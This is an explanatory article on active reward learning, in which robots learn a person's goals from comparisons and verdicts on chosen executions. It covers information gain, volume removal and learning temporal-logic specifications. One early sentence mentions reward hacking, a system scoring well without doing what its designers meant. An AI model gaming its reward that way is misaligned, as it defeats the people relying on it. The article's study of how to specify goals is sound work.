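# Active learning of rewards and task specifications from expert judgements of chosen executions

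## How can a system learn a goal by asking about behaviour?

In active reward learning, a machine learns what a person wants it to do by showing them examples of behaviour and asking for their judgement. It uses each answer to choose what to show next. Most of this work comes from robotics, where the behaviour might be a robot arm carrying a cup or a car changing lanes. Each judgement takes someone's time, so researchers compare methods by how much they can learn from a few answers. Usually the person picks the better of two runs, and the machine learns a numerical score for behaviour. It can also learn rules, such as "never do this before that".

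### Why not write the goal down, or demonstrate it?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to get a high score, but somebody has to supply the score. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, observe that even specialists mostly design theirs by trial and error. These scores still go wrong. The system may score well without doing what its designers meant (reward hacking), or the score may rank behaviours in an order that people would reject.

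Specifying a goal by hand is hard partly because some of what people want can't be measured directly. Passengers want a comfortable ride, but no sensor measures comfort, so a designer has to substitute something a sensor does measure, and the system can then score well on the substitute without making the ride comfortable. The designer also has to set trade-offs. Even with good measurements of travel time and smoothness, they must decide how many seconds one hard brake is worth. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) starts from this problem. People struggle to say how much reward a run of behaviour deserves, so the method asks them only which of two runs they prefer.

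Another option is to learn the goal from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning takes examples of good behaviour and infers the score that would explain them. Its basic problem, which Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) set out in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that many different scores explain the same behaviour equally well. Suppose the owner of a kitchen guides a robot arm in a wide arc around a table where a person is sitting with a laptop. The arc could be meant to protect the laptop or the person. Ten more demonstrations in the same kitchen would not settle which, because both explanations predict the same arc.

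Real demonstrations are also imperfect. An arm with many joints is hard to steer by hand, and people don't always behave as they would like a machine to behave. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) cites evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. People also lose concentration. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a knife through a cluttered kitchen, who reliably avoids the stove and the overhead rack but sometimes lets the knife drift close to people. A learner that treats this lapse as intentional will conclude that the teacher cares little about keeping knives away from people.

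### A robot, a mug of coffee and some vocabulary

Merker and colleagues also simulated a scene similar to the kitchen above. An arm carries a cup of coffee across a workspace that holds a laptop, a person and some irrelevant clutter, including an apple and a fork. This example is enough to explain the terms used in the rest of the subject.

The *state* is where everything is at a given moment, and an *action* is something the robot does, such as turning a joint. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An *execution* is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run, from lifting the cup to setting it down. Many papers call this a trajectory. The *expert* is the person who knows how the robot should carry the coffee, in this case the owner of the kitchen, who need not know anything about robots.

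A *reward function* gives each execution a number, higher being better. The usual choice is a weighted sum of measurable features,

R(execution) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

and in the coffee scene the features that matter are distance from the laptop, distance from the person, height above the table and how upright the cup stays. The robot can compute all four for any path. What it lacks is the weights. A *specification* is a different way to state the goal: it sorts executions into acceptable and unacceptable ones ("keep the cup upright until it reaches the table, and never pass over the laptop"), and researchers often write it as a logical formula.

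Since the weights are unknown, the robot maintains a *belief*, a probability distribution over the reward functions or specifications the expert might have in mind. Four continuous weights have infinitely many combinations, so in practice the software keeps a sample of candidate weightings, with more of them where the probability is high. A *query* is a question for the expert. The *answer model* gives the probability of each answer for a given query and candidate objective. The *acquisition function* scores possible queries so that the system can rank them. A common choice is information gain, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the objective.

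### The loop

Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library that collects many of these methods, describe a cycle that nearly all of them share:

1. Start with a belief. With nothing to go on, give every candidate objective the same probability.
2. Score the possible queries with the acquisition function, and put the best one to the expert.
3. Get the answer.
4. Update the belief by Bayes' rule: multiply the old probability of each candidate by the probability that the answer model gives to this answer under that candidate, then rescale so that everything sums to one.
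5. Go back to step 2, or stop and act on the belief.

In symbols, step 4 is P(objective | answer) ∝ P(answer | query, objective) × P(objective). Applying this update after each answer assumes that the answer depends only on the current query and the expert's real objective. The assumption fails if the expert gets tired or changes their mind after seeing what the robot can do.

The cycle has changed little, though the models and questions have become more complex. *CRED* (2026), which designs both the question and the environment in which it is set, still starts from a uniform belief and runs for a fixed number of rounds. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compresses a reward model's parameters into a smaller space and keeps a Gaussian (bell-shaped) belief over that space. Its three-line main loop computes a query, gets a label and updates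 the belief, repeating until the query budget runs out.

In principle, the system can act on its belief by averaging each behaviour's reward over all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, and choosing the behaviour with the highest average.

### One answer, worked through

Step 4 needs an answer model, and for comparisons the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. The chance that the expert prefers execution A to execution B is

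P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the expert is equally likely to choose either execution. As the difference grows, the expert becomes nearly certain to choose the one with the higher reward. Many papers multiply the rewards by a constant, which Bıyık calls the rationality coefficient, to set how closely the expert's choices follow the rewards.

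In the kitchen example, two hypotheses remain after the demonstrated arc, and the robot gives each probability 1/2. Under the first, the owner mainly wants hot coffee kept away from the person. Under the second, the owner is worried about the laptop. The robot constructs two paths that were not in any demonstration. Path A stays far from the person but goes close to the laptop, while path B avoids the laptop but passes by the person's elbow. The rewards for A and B are 2 and 0 under the first hypothesis, and 0 and 1 under the second.

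| | Owner cares about the person | Owner cares about the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before asking | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rewards of A and B | 2 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Chance of the answer "A" | 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88 | 1 / 3.72 = 0.27 |
| Old probability × chance of "A" | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Probability after the answer "A" | 0.77 | 0.23 |

The owner picks A, and the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 0.50 to 0.77. One answer does not settle the matter, because under the model an owner who cares about the laptop would still pick A about a quarter of the time. A second pair with the same rewards and the same answer would raise the probability to 0.91. If the owner had picked B from the first pair, it would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.14. That drop is larger than the rise because A was more probable under the first hypothesis than B was under the second.

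Now the robot has to carry some coffee. Averaged over the updated belief, path A is worth about 1.5 and path B about 0.2, so the robot takes A. It would also have taken A before asking, when the values were 1.0 and 0.5, but the question was worth asking because the answer "B" would have reversed the choice.

If the two paths in a query instead keep the same distances from the laptop and the person, and differ only in how near they pass to the apple, both hypotheses predict that the owner is equally likely to choose either path. The system's belief then stays the same whatever the owner answers. Most of the work in this field goes into avoiding such queries.

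Shi and Knox do without probabilities. They use each answer to cut the space of possible weights in two and keep only the side that agrees with it, choosing each question so that it divides the remaining region roughly in half. This gives guarantees on the number of questions, but one mistaken answer permanently discards the true weights. Under Bayes' rule with the Bradley–Terry model, a mistake lowers the probability of the true weights, and later answers can restore it.

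### Active and passive learning

A passive learner uses the data it is given, whether demonstrations the expert chose to give or pairs of executions drawn at random, while an active learner chooses which executions the expert judges. This choice matters a great deal for comparisons because each one provides so little information. A demonstration records what the expert did at every moment, but a choice between two executions yields at most one bit, as Bıyık and colleagues point out. A carelessly chosen pair can easily yield almost nothing.

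Lopes and colleagues use a toy problem that clearly shows the advantage of choosing queries. Their system picks a state and asks what the expert would do there. This differs slightly from asking for a comparison, but the same reasoning applies. The world is a line of 21 positions from −1 to 1, the reward peaks at 0.15, and the correct move is always towards the peak. The initial demonstration covers only the three positions at each end, so the peak could lie in any of sixteen gaps between neighbouring positions. The system asked about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, in that order, which placed the peak between 0.1 and 0.2. Repeatedly halving the sixteen gaps would also take four questions. A passive learner might instead be shown the correct move at −0.5, which adds no information once the expert has said to go right at 0.

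In a larger test, on a 15-by-15 grid where only the position of a single goal was unknown, chosen questions reached the same error as random ones with about a third of the samples, averaged over 50 trials. The advantage disappeared when the same researchers tried a 10-by-10 grid in which every square could have its own unrelated reward. They explain, convincingly, that when rewards are unrelated, an answer about one square gives no information about the others, so no question is much better than another. Active learning helps when the candidate objectives share some structure that makes an answer about one case informative about others. The coffee robot's weighted features provide that structure, since a single answer about the person's elbow changes the robot's predictions for every path that goes near a person.

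A system can learn from both demonstrations and comparisons. Bıyık argues for starting with demonstrations, to get a rough idea of what the expert wants, and then using comparisons to fill in the details, and proves that this is the most efficient order. Merker and colleagues accept this order but find that a belief built from demonstrations carries over the demonstrations' mistakes, including false confidence about features the teacher wasn't attending to. The robot then has to use its first questions to correct those mistakes. To avoid this, Merker and colleagues keep the belief about features the demonstrations covered well and reset it to uncertainty for the neglected ones. In simulation, this beat the standard starting belief by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

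### Where the idea came from

The mathematics behind this loop predates its use in robots. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) used Shannon's information theory to measure how much an experimenter can expect to learn from an experiment, given what they already believe. Lindley was concerned with experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision, and the work became one of the foundations of Bayesian experimental design. Most of the loop follows from treating a question as the experiment and a person's goal as the unknown quantity.

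Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, describe a system for advising women on prenatal testing, where the best course depends on how a woman weighs the risk of miscarriage against the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Their model had 108 possible outcomes, too many to ask about one by one. The system started from a belief based on other women's recorded preferences, asked yes-or-no questions about hypothetical gambles, and chose each question by how much it expected the answer to improve the recommendation. On preferences recorded from 51 women, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, at the looser of two stopping thresholds, though the worst case took 16. These tests replayed stored preferences, so they don't account for people getting confused or bored during questioning. A later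 paper, *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, explains why so few questions can be enough. A good decision rarely requires full knowledge of what somebody wants, because many of their preferences concern things that can't happen in the case at hand or would barely change the outcome.

Lopes and colleagues brought active questioning to inverse reinforcement learning in 2009. In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues applied it to comparisons between whole executions in simulated driving. Their system generated pairs of manoeuvres that obeyed the physics of the car, and picked the pair whose answer should rule out the largest volume of candidate reward functions. It converged on the right reward faster than methods that chose questions passively or didn't generate their own, and the team then tested it with human participants.

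## Which question is the most informative?

The coffee robot can ask its owner to compare two paths that treat the laptop and the person differently, or two paths that differ only in how near they pass to the apple. A sensible acquisition function should rank the apple question last, but volume removal, the score that Sadigh and colleagues used for driving, can rank it first. Measuring the value of both kinds of question in the same unit shows why.

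### Entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

The logarithm is to base 2, so entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy is 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and zero for a coin with two heads. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, and finding out which one occurred takes two yes-or-no questions.

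A system that asks questions is uncertain about both the expert's objective and the expert's next answer. In the kitchen, each hypothesis starts with probability 1/2, so the belief about the objective has an entropy of 1 bit. To predict the answer, the robot averages the answer model over its belief. The answer "A" has probability 0.88 under one hypothesis and 0.27 under the other, which average to 0.57, so the predicted answer has an entropy of 0.98 bits.

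Each question is meant to reduce uncertainty about the objective. The entropy of the answer is a tempting substitute for that uncertainty because it is much easier to calculate. A comparison has two possible answers, while the objective may have many continuous weights.

### Asking where the answer is hardest to predict

Uncertainty sampling scores each query by the entropy of the predicted answer and asks the query with the highest score. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which compares ways of choosing preference data for language models, lists this method among the classic acquisition functions, along with a version that uses the margin instead of entropy. The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. With only two possible answers, both versions choose the query whose predicted probabilities are closest to 50:50.

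Uncertainty sampling rightly avoids questions whose answers the robot can already predict, since those answers teach it nothing. But an answer can also be unpredictable because the expert has no preference. The owner has no preference on the apple question and is equally likely to give either answer, so the predicted answer has the full 1 bit of entropy. Uncertainty sampling therefore ranks this question above every question whose two answers are not equally likely.

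### Volume removal and the simulated car

Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the driving work in detail. The reward is a weighted sum of five features: distance from the edges of the road, position in the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and distance from another car. Doubling every weight would not change which of two drives has the higher reward, so Sadigh confines the weights to a ball of radius one. At the start, every point in the ball is equally likely.

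Each query has a scenario, which fixes where the cars start and what the other car does, and two possible drives through it. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the two rewards, which for a weighted sum is

R(A) − R(B) = w₁ × (difference in feature 1) + w₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …

A question therefore corresponds to a flat cut through the centre of the ball. Weightings on one side favour drive A, and those on the other favour drive B. The answer lowers the probability of the weightings that favour the drive that wasn't chosen.

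Volume removal measures how far the candidates' total probability falls below one during a Bayesian update, before rescaling. In the coffee example, the answer "A" left 0.44 + 0.13 = 0.57 and so removed 0.43. The answer "B" would have removed 0.57.

What remains after an answer is always equal to the predicted probability of that answer. The expected removal is therefore

P(A) × (1 − P(A)) + P(B) × (1 − P(B)) = 1 − P(A)² − P(B)²,

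which comes to 0.489 for the coffee question. Sadigh's algorithm maximises a slightly different quantity, the volume removed by whichever answer removes less. The thesis shows that this leads to the same choice of query, because the two probabilities must add up to one. Either way the score is highest at 50:50 and depends on nothing except the predicted odds. For a choice between two executions, then, volume removal ranks queries in exactly the same order as uncertainty sampling, although the idea behind it sounds quite different.

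A query must score well, and the car must be able to perform both of its drives. Sadigh approximates the expected removal by averaging over a sample of weightings drawn from the belief. This average changes smoothly with the starting positions and the car's controls, so an optimiser can adjust them step by step to raise the score. The resulting drives are made specifically for the query, and their scenario may be rare on real roads.

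To test this in simulation, Sadigh used an ideal user with known weights and measured alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the sampled weights and the true ones. Alignment starts at 0 and would reach 1 for a perfect match. One baseline picked scenarios at random, drew two sets of weights from the current belief and showed the best drive for each. Another searched a fixed set of sampled queries for the one that removed the most volume. The full method beat both, and after 200 questions its belief had settled close to the true weights.

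A further test helps explain why generating queries was useful. Sadigh let the methods pick any difference in features, without having to find two drives that produced it. Active choice still helped, but optimisation no longer did better than the fixed set. A sampled set covers the feature differences well because there are only five, but a fixed set can easily miss the good questions in the much larger space of possible drives.

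Sessions with people were much shorter, with ten questions each, and the system started from a reference belief instead of a uniform one. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, the best drives under the learned weights, slightly altered weights and greatly altered weights. They preferred the drives from the learned weights. However, most participants' learned weights were very similar, so the study does not show that the method can pick up individual taste. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the limited features and the simulator. The shared starting belief may also have contributed, since ten answers can change it only by a limited amount.

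### The best question is two copies of the same drive

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a query whose options are all identical achieves the highest possible score under volume removal. The proof is short:

1. With K options, the expected volume removed is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the K answers.
2. The probabilities add up to one, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. Each is then 1/K, and the squares add up to 1/K.
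3. No query can therefore score more than 1 − 1/K.
4. If the options are identical, the answer model gives each of them probability 1/K whatever the objective, so the query scores exactly 1 − 1/K.

(The printed proof squares the probabilities under each objective before averaging. That would give a perfectly informative question a score of 0, which contradicts the paper's own example. Averaging first, as its sampling formula does, fixes this, and the theorem holds either way.)

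The flaw is measuring the volume before rescaling. When the expert answers a question about two identical drives, every candidate weighting loses half its probability. This removes half the volume, the most any two-option question can remove on average. But because every candidate loses the same share, rescaling restores the old belief exactly.

Yet volume removal had worked in Sadigh's experiments. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the score has many local peaks, and the optimiser usually stops at one of these, where the question is often reasonable. By this account, a better optimiser would have found worse questions. Sadigh's thesis suggests another possible reason. To speed up sampling, it replaces the Bradley–Terry probabilities with a simpler function that lowers the probability only of weightings on the losing side of the cut. If that function also scores the queries, two identical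 drives remove no volume, because neither side loses, and the theorem would not apply, because it concerns volume removal with the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

In practice, nearly identical options are a bigger problem. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the right one, so the robot asks whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. This would be an excellent question for a perfectly reliable expert, since either answer eliminates half of the range, but a real person can't see the difference between the two speeds.

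Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer developed a score called disagreement because volume removal often presented people with very similar executions. Bıyık and colleagues include this score in the APReL library.

### Subtracting the expert's own uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues chose information gain as the alternative. In terms of entropy, it is

information gain = H(objective) − expected H(objective after the answer).

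For the coffee question, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. The answer "A" would change the probabilities to 0.77 and 0.23, which leaves 0.78 bits. The answer "B" would change them to 0.14 and 0.86, which leaves 0.58 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.70 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.30 bits.

That was easy with two hypotheses. With continuous weights, the system would have to work out a complicated new belief for each possible answer to each query it considers. Bayes' rule provides a shortcut. Rearranged, it reads

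P(objective | answer) / P(objective) = P(answer | objective) / P(answer).

Now take the logarithm of both sides and average over every combination of objective and answer, weighted by how probable each combination is. The left side turns into the definition of information gain above. The right side turns into

information gain = H(answer) − expected H(answer | objective).

H(answer) is the system's uncertainty about what the expert will say, which is also the quantity that uncertainty sampling maximises. The term after the minus sign is the expert's expected uncertainty. To calculate it, the system works out how undecided an expert would be under each candidate objective and averages the results. In the kitchen, an owner who cares about the person would answer with odds of 88:12, an entropy of 0.53 bits, and one who cares about the laptop would answer with odds of 27:73, or 0.84 bits. The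 average is 0.68, and 0.98 − 0.68 again gives 0.30 bits.

If experts always chose the execution with the higher reward, the subtracted term would be zero and information gain would be the same as uncertainty sampling. The two scores differ only because people can be undecided. Information gain also takes little extra computation compared with volume removal. Both methods use the probability of each answer under each sampled candidate, and Bıyık and colleagues show that their computing time grows at the same rate.

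The plate example shows how much the subtraction matters. Suppose the person's reward falls by one point for every metre per second between the robot's speed and their favourite speed. Someone who likes slow movements will choose 4.9 over 5.1 m/s only 55% of the time, so the question yields about 0.007 bits. A choice between 2 and 8 m/s also divides the range at 5 m/s, but most people would have a clear preference, so it yields about 0.76 bits, roughly a hundred times as much. Volume removal gives both questions the same score, 0.5.

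Bıyık and colleagues describe the resulting questions as easy, but being easy does not make a question informative. If path A spills the coffee, both kinds of owner might reject it 95% of the time. The owner's uncertainty about the answer would be only 0.29 bits, but the robot's would be the same, so the information gain, which is the difference between them, would be zero. Information gain is high when people with different objectives would give confident but opposite answers.

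### Three questions for the kitchen

The table below applies all three scores to the two equally likely hypotheses in the coffee example. The perfect question is an idealisation in which the two kinds of owner always give opposite answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, real questions can only approach this. If each owner preferred their favoured option by five points of reward, the question would provide 0.94 bits.

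| | Apple question | Coffee question | Perfect question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "A" if the owner cares about the person | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Chance of "A" if the owner cares about the laptop | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Uncertainty sampling: system's uncertainty, in bits | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Volume removal | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.500 |
| Expert's expected uncertainty, in bits | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
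| Information gain, in bits | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Uncertainty sampling and volume removal give the apple question the same score as the perfect one, and they score both above the coffee question, whose odds are slightly uneven. A robot using either method to choose between only the apple and coffee questions would ask about the apple and learn nothing. Its belief would not change, so it could keep asking about the apple indefinitely.

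Information gain ranks the three correctly if the answer model is accurate. In the model, how easy a question is depends on the difference in reward, but people may find a question hard for other reasons. A small tilt of the cup may matter a lot to the owner but be hard to see on a video. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person, and suggest learning that model for each user.

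### Simulated users

To compare the scores, Bıyık and colleagues ran simulations in four environments. One was an abstract system with six state variables and three controls. The others were a driving task like Sadigh's, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot (a wheeled base with one arm) that reaches for a goal among obstacles. They drew 100 sets of reward weights at random and simulated a user for each, using the Bradley–Terry model to generate answers. To save time, they generated 500,000 random queries in advance and had each method pick from this list.

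Information gain aligned the learned weights with the true ones faster than volume removal in all four environments. It was also faster when users could answer "about equal", an option that helps volume removal because identical executions are then no longer its best query. Information gain was also faster in the three environments other than Fetch when the software constructed queries from scratch instead of choosing them from a list.

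They also counted how often the simulated users mistakenly picked the execution with the lower reward. Questions chosen by information gain led to far fewer mistakes than those chosen by volume removal, particularly early on, when the system knows least and a wrong answer can mislead it. Information gain led to only slightly fewer mistakes than random questions did, which means that volume removal was choosing questions that were harder than random ones.

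In these simulations, the users answered according to exactly the model that the system used to predict their answers, which favours information gain. The results confirm that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but they can't show whether people find the questions easier.

### People

Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each person first ranked a list of features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. In each task they answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. After each question, they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and reported whether they could tell the options apart.

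People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't distinguish, while information gain avoided these. The difference was statistically significant in the driving and tossing tasks.

The aim is a robot that behaves as people would like, so at the end of the driving and tossing tasks, participants watched two executions, one optimised for the weights learned through information gain and one for the weights learned through volume removal. They preferred the information-gain version in both tasks. The Fetch robot was not tested this way because optimising its movements would have taken too long.

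This is the most useful result in the study because it doesn't depend on the answer model being right. But the experiment was small and didn't test random questions. Random questions came close in the simulated error counts, so people might have found them nearly as easy. The ranking exercise at the start may also have made participants more consistent than ordinary users would be.

Volume removal can still produce a robot that people like. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), 15 people trained a Fetch arm in two ways, with five demonstrations and with a single demonstration followed by 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. Participants thought the robot trained with comparisons did the task better, and they preferred to train it that way, but they did not find that method any easier. Several complained of waiting about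 45 seconds for the software to generate each question, and one found the comparison questions "tricky" to understand.

### When the reward is not a weighted sum

A weighted sum can't express every preference. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that plays a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, which different users value differently. With a weighted sum, the designer would have to supply extra features, such as the distance to each target. A more flexible reward function needs only the speed and angle of the shot, but the belief can then no longer be a distribution over a short list of weights.

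They use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. For any two executions it provides an expected difference in reward, m, and a variance, v, which shows how unsure the system is about that difference. The answer model is a close relative of Bradley–Terry, the probit model, which adds bell-shaped noise to the difference in reward and has the expert choose according to the result. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which uses the same approach to find the vibration patterns a person likes, writes the information gain for a pair as

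h(Φ(m / √(v + σ²))) − average over z of h(Φ((m + z√v) / σ)).

Here h(p) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p, Φ turns a difference in reward into a probability, σ is the size of the noise in the expert's answers, and z is a random draw from the standard bell curve. As before, the formula subtracts the expert's uncertainty from the system's.

A pair scores well if m is near zero and v is large, meaning that neither execution is clearly favored but the gap between them could be wide in either direction. If the two executions are identical, m and v are both zero, each term equals 1 bit, and the gain is zero. If m is zero, the question is worth 0.28 bits when the uncertainty about the gap, √v, equals the noise σ, and about 0.67 bits when √v is three times σ. Uncertainty sampling would give all three pairs the maximum score.

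The same score is now used in settings far from Sadigh's five driving features. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* applies it to neural reward models, with the model's parameters in place of the weights. Merker and colleagues use it to choose a robot's questions after the robot has watched demonstrations. The robot starts out uncertain about the features that the teacher neglected, so pairs of paths that differ in those features automatically have the highest information gain. Before each question, the robot also sets the expected reliability of the answer on each feature, based on which features it predicts the person will attend to.

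Whoever uses the score has to decide what the information should be about. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare pairs of outcomes from real patients. The system chooses the comparisons that reveal the most about how much better one treatment is than another, averaged over the patients of interest, rather than those that reveal the most about how clinicians weigh one outcome against another. A comparison scores zero if it would tell the system more about the clinicians' preferences without changing its estimate of the treatment effect.

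## How can a robot learn the rules of a task from verdicts on its own executions?

Suppose a household wants the plate on the table before the bowl. Once both are in place, the table looks the same whichever came first, so a reward that depends only on the current state can't distinguish a right execution from a wrong one. Most planning and reinforcement learning methods make the Markov assumption that the current state contains everything that matters from then on. Shah and Shah (2018) point out in *Interactive Robot Training for Temporal Tasks* that tasks like this one break the assumption, because judging an execution requires its whole history.

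A designer could make the weighted sum account for order by adding a feature that records whether the plate was placed before the bowl. But eight objects make 28 pairs, and the designer would have to guess which pairs need one. A specification can state the order directly. To learn the specification, the robot can lay the table and ask the expert whether the execution was acceptable.

### Eventually, always and until

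Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, is the usual language for such rules. Its formulas consist of propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step ("the bowl is in its place"), joined by the ordinary words "and", "or" and "not" and by a few operators about time:

- F p, "eventually p", means that p is true now or at some later step.
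- G p, "always p", means that p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q, "p until q", means that q becomes true at some step and that p is true at every step before it.

There is also an operator for "at the next step". Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, explain their method with a robot that can place a fork, a bowl and a plate. It has two candidate specifications:

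- *Plate-first*: never place the fork, eventually place the bowl, and don't place the bowl until the plate is there. In symbols, G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl ∧ (¬Bowl U Plate), where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".
- *Plate-optional*: never place the fork, and eventually place the bowl. In symbols, G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl.

Plate-first contains both clauses of plate-optional and adds a third, so every execution that satisfies plate-first also satisfies plate-optional. The reverse is false. A robot that serves only the bowl satisfies plate-optional but violates plate-first, because "until" requires that the plate eventually arrive. The paper states the implication backwards, though its calculations use the correct direction.

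Few householders would want to write such formulas. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes two ways to get them. A person can state the formula, either directly or in an easier format such as structured English, or software can learn it from examples of good and perhaps bad behaviour. Shah and colleagues use the second method. An expert gives a couple of demonstrations and then judges executions that the robot chooses.

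### A template for the rules of a task

Temporal logic can express far more rules than anyone needs for laying a table. Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, cut the candidates down in 2018 to formulas with three parts, all of which an execution must satisfy:

1. Conditions that must always hold, such as keeping the hands clear of the centrepiece: G(condition).
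2. Subtasks that the robot must complete, such as placing the bowl: F(subtask done).
3. Orders between subtasks, such as plate before bowl: ¬(second done) U (first done).

Clauses of the second and third kinds can also be conditional. For example, the robot may need to place the bowl only if the meal includes soup. The designer supplies the lists of possible conditions and subtasks, along with software that recognises them from sensor data. The robot only has to learn which items on those lists belong in the formula.

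That still leaves many possible formulas. Suppose there are five possible conditions and five subtasks, and the subtasks are arranged in separate chains, each with a fixed order and no constraints between chains. There are 32 ways to choose the conditions, 32 ways to choose the subtasks and 501 ways to arrange the chains, which makes about 513,000 formulas. The software therefore moves at random from formula to formula instead of calculating a probability for each. It visits each formula roughly in proportion to its probability, and the record of its visits serves as the belief. The starting belief gives each listed condition and each subtask an 80% chance of being in the formula.

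### Why a stricter formula gains from every demonstration

To update the belief, the robot needs to know how probable a demonstration is under each candidate formula. Since it has no model of how the expert moves, Shah and colleagues substitute a counting argument. A formula with N clauses allows 2^N combinations of true and false clauses. They treat these as equally likely, and only one of them, with every clause true, is acceptable. Acceptable executions thus make up 1/2^N of the total. An expert who picks one of them at random will pick any particular one with a probability proportional to 2^N, because a stricter formula leaves fewer to choose from. When a demonstration satisfies two formulas with N₁ and N₂ clauses, it multiplies the odds of the first against the second by

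2^N₁ / 2^N₂.

Plate-first has three clauses and plate-optional has two. A demonstration in which the expert places the plate and then the bowl satisfies both but doubles the odds of plate-first. This is reasonable if the expert chooses at random. An expert who didn't care about the plate would sometimes leave it out or place it late, so each demonstration with the plate first makes chance a less likely explanation.

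An unacceptable execution can have any of the other 2^N − 1 combinations. Unacceptable executions make up (2^N − 1)/2^N of the total, so each has a probability proportional to 2^N / (2^N − 1). If an execution that the expert rejects violates both formulas, it multiplies the odds by

[2^N₁ × (2^N₂ − 1)] / [2^N₂ × (2^N₁ − 1)].

For the two dinner formulas, the ratio is (8 × 3) / (4 × 7) = 6/7, so a rejected execution with the fork on the table barely changes the belief. The 2020 paper prints 2^N₁ instead of 2^N₂ in the denominator. That would give 3/7 and wrongly cut the odds of plate-first by more than half. The paper also mislabels the execution as acceptable. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) gives the correct ratio.

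A demonstration that violates a formula has a small but nonzero probability under that formula, so a single violation doesn't eliminate the formula. This probability is set so that one violation cancels the effect of four demonstrations that fit.

### Acting on several formulas at once

After a few demonstrations the robot usually has many plausible formulas, and it has to lay the table anyway. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, define four ways to satisfy a belief over formulas. The robot can satisfy only the most likely formula, or as many formulas as possible regardless of their probabilities. It can drop the least likely formulas up to a chosen risk of failure and work with those that remain. Or it can follow what they call the minimum regret criterion, which gives an execution the reward

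R = sum over formulas of P(formula) × (+1 if the execution satisfies it, −1 if not).

R equals twice the probability that the expert would accept the execution, minus one, so a robot that maximises R also maximises its chance of acceptance. Suppose plate-first has probability 0.3 and plate-optional has probability 0.7. Serving the bowl alone satisfies the more likely formula but gives only R = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both formulas and gives R = 1.

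A robot can't learn to maximise this reward just by looking at the table, for the reason given at the start. It also needs a memory, which has to hold only what the formulas need. After each step, the software rewrites every formula as the requirement that remains. Once the plate is on the table, plate-first requires nothing more about plates and turns into plate-optional. If the bowl arrives before the plate, plate-first turns into "false" and stays there. Together, the remaining formulas are the state of a small device called a reward machine, which gives a reward only when every formula has reached a final state. If the robot's state includes the machine's state, the Markov assumption holds again and ordinary reinforcement learning works.

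Plate-first alone can be in four such states and plate-optional alone in three, which would make twelve combinations. Only five can occur, because some combinations are contradictory. For example, no execution satisfies plate-first while violating plate-optional. In the worst case the machine grows exponentially with the number of formulas, but formulas learned from the same demonstrations overlap a great deal.

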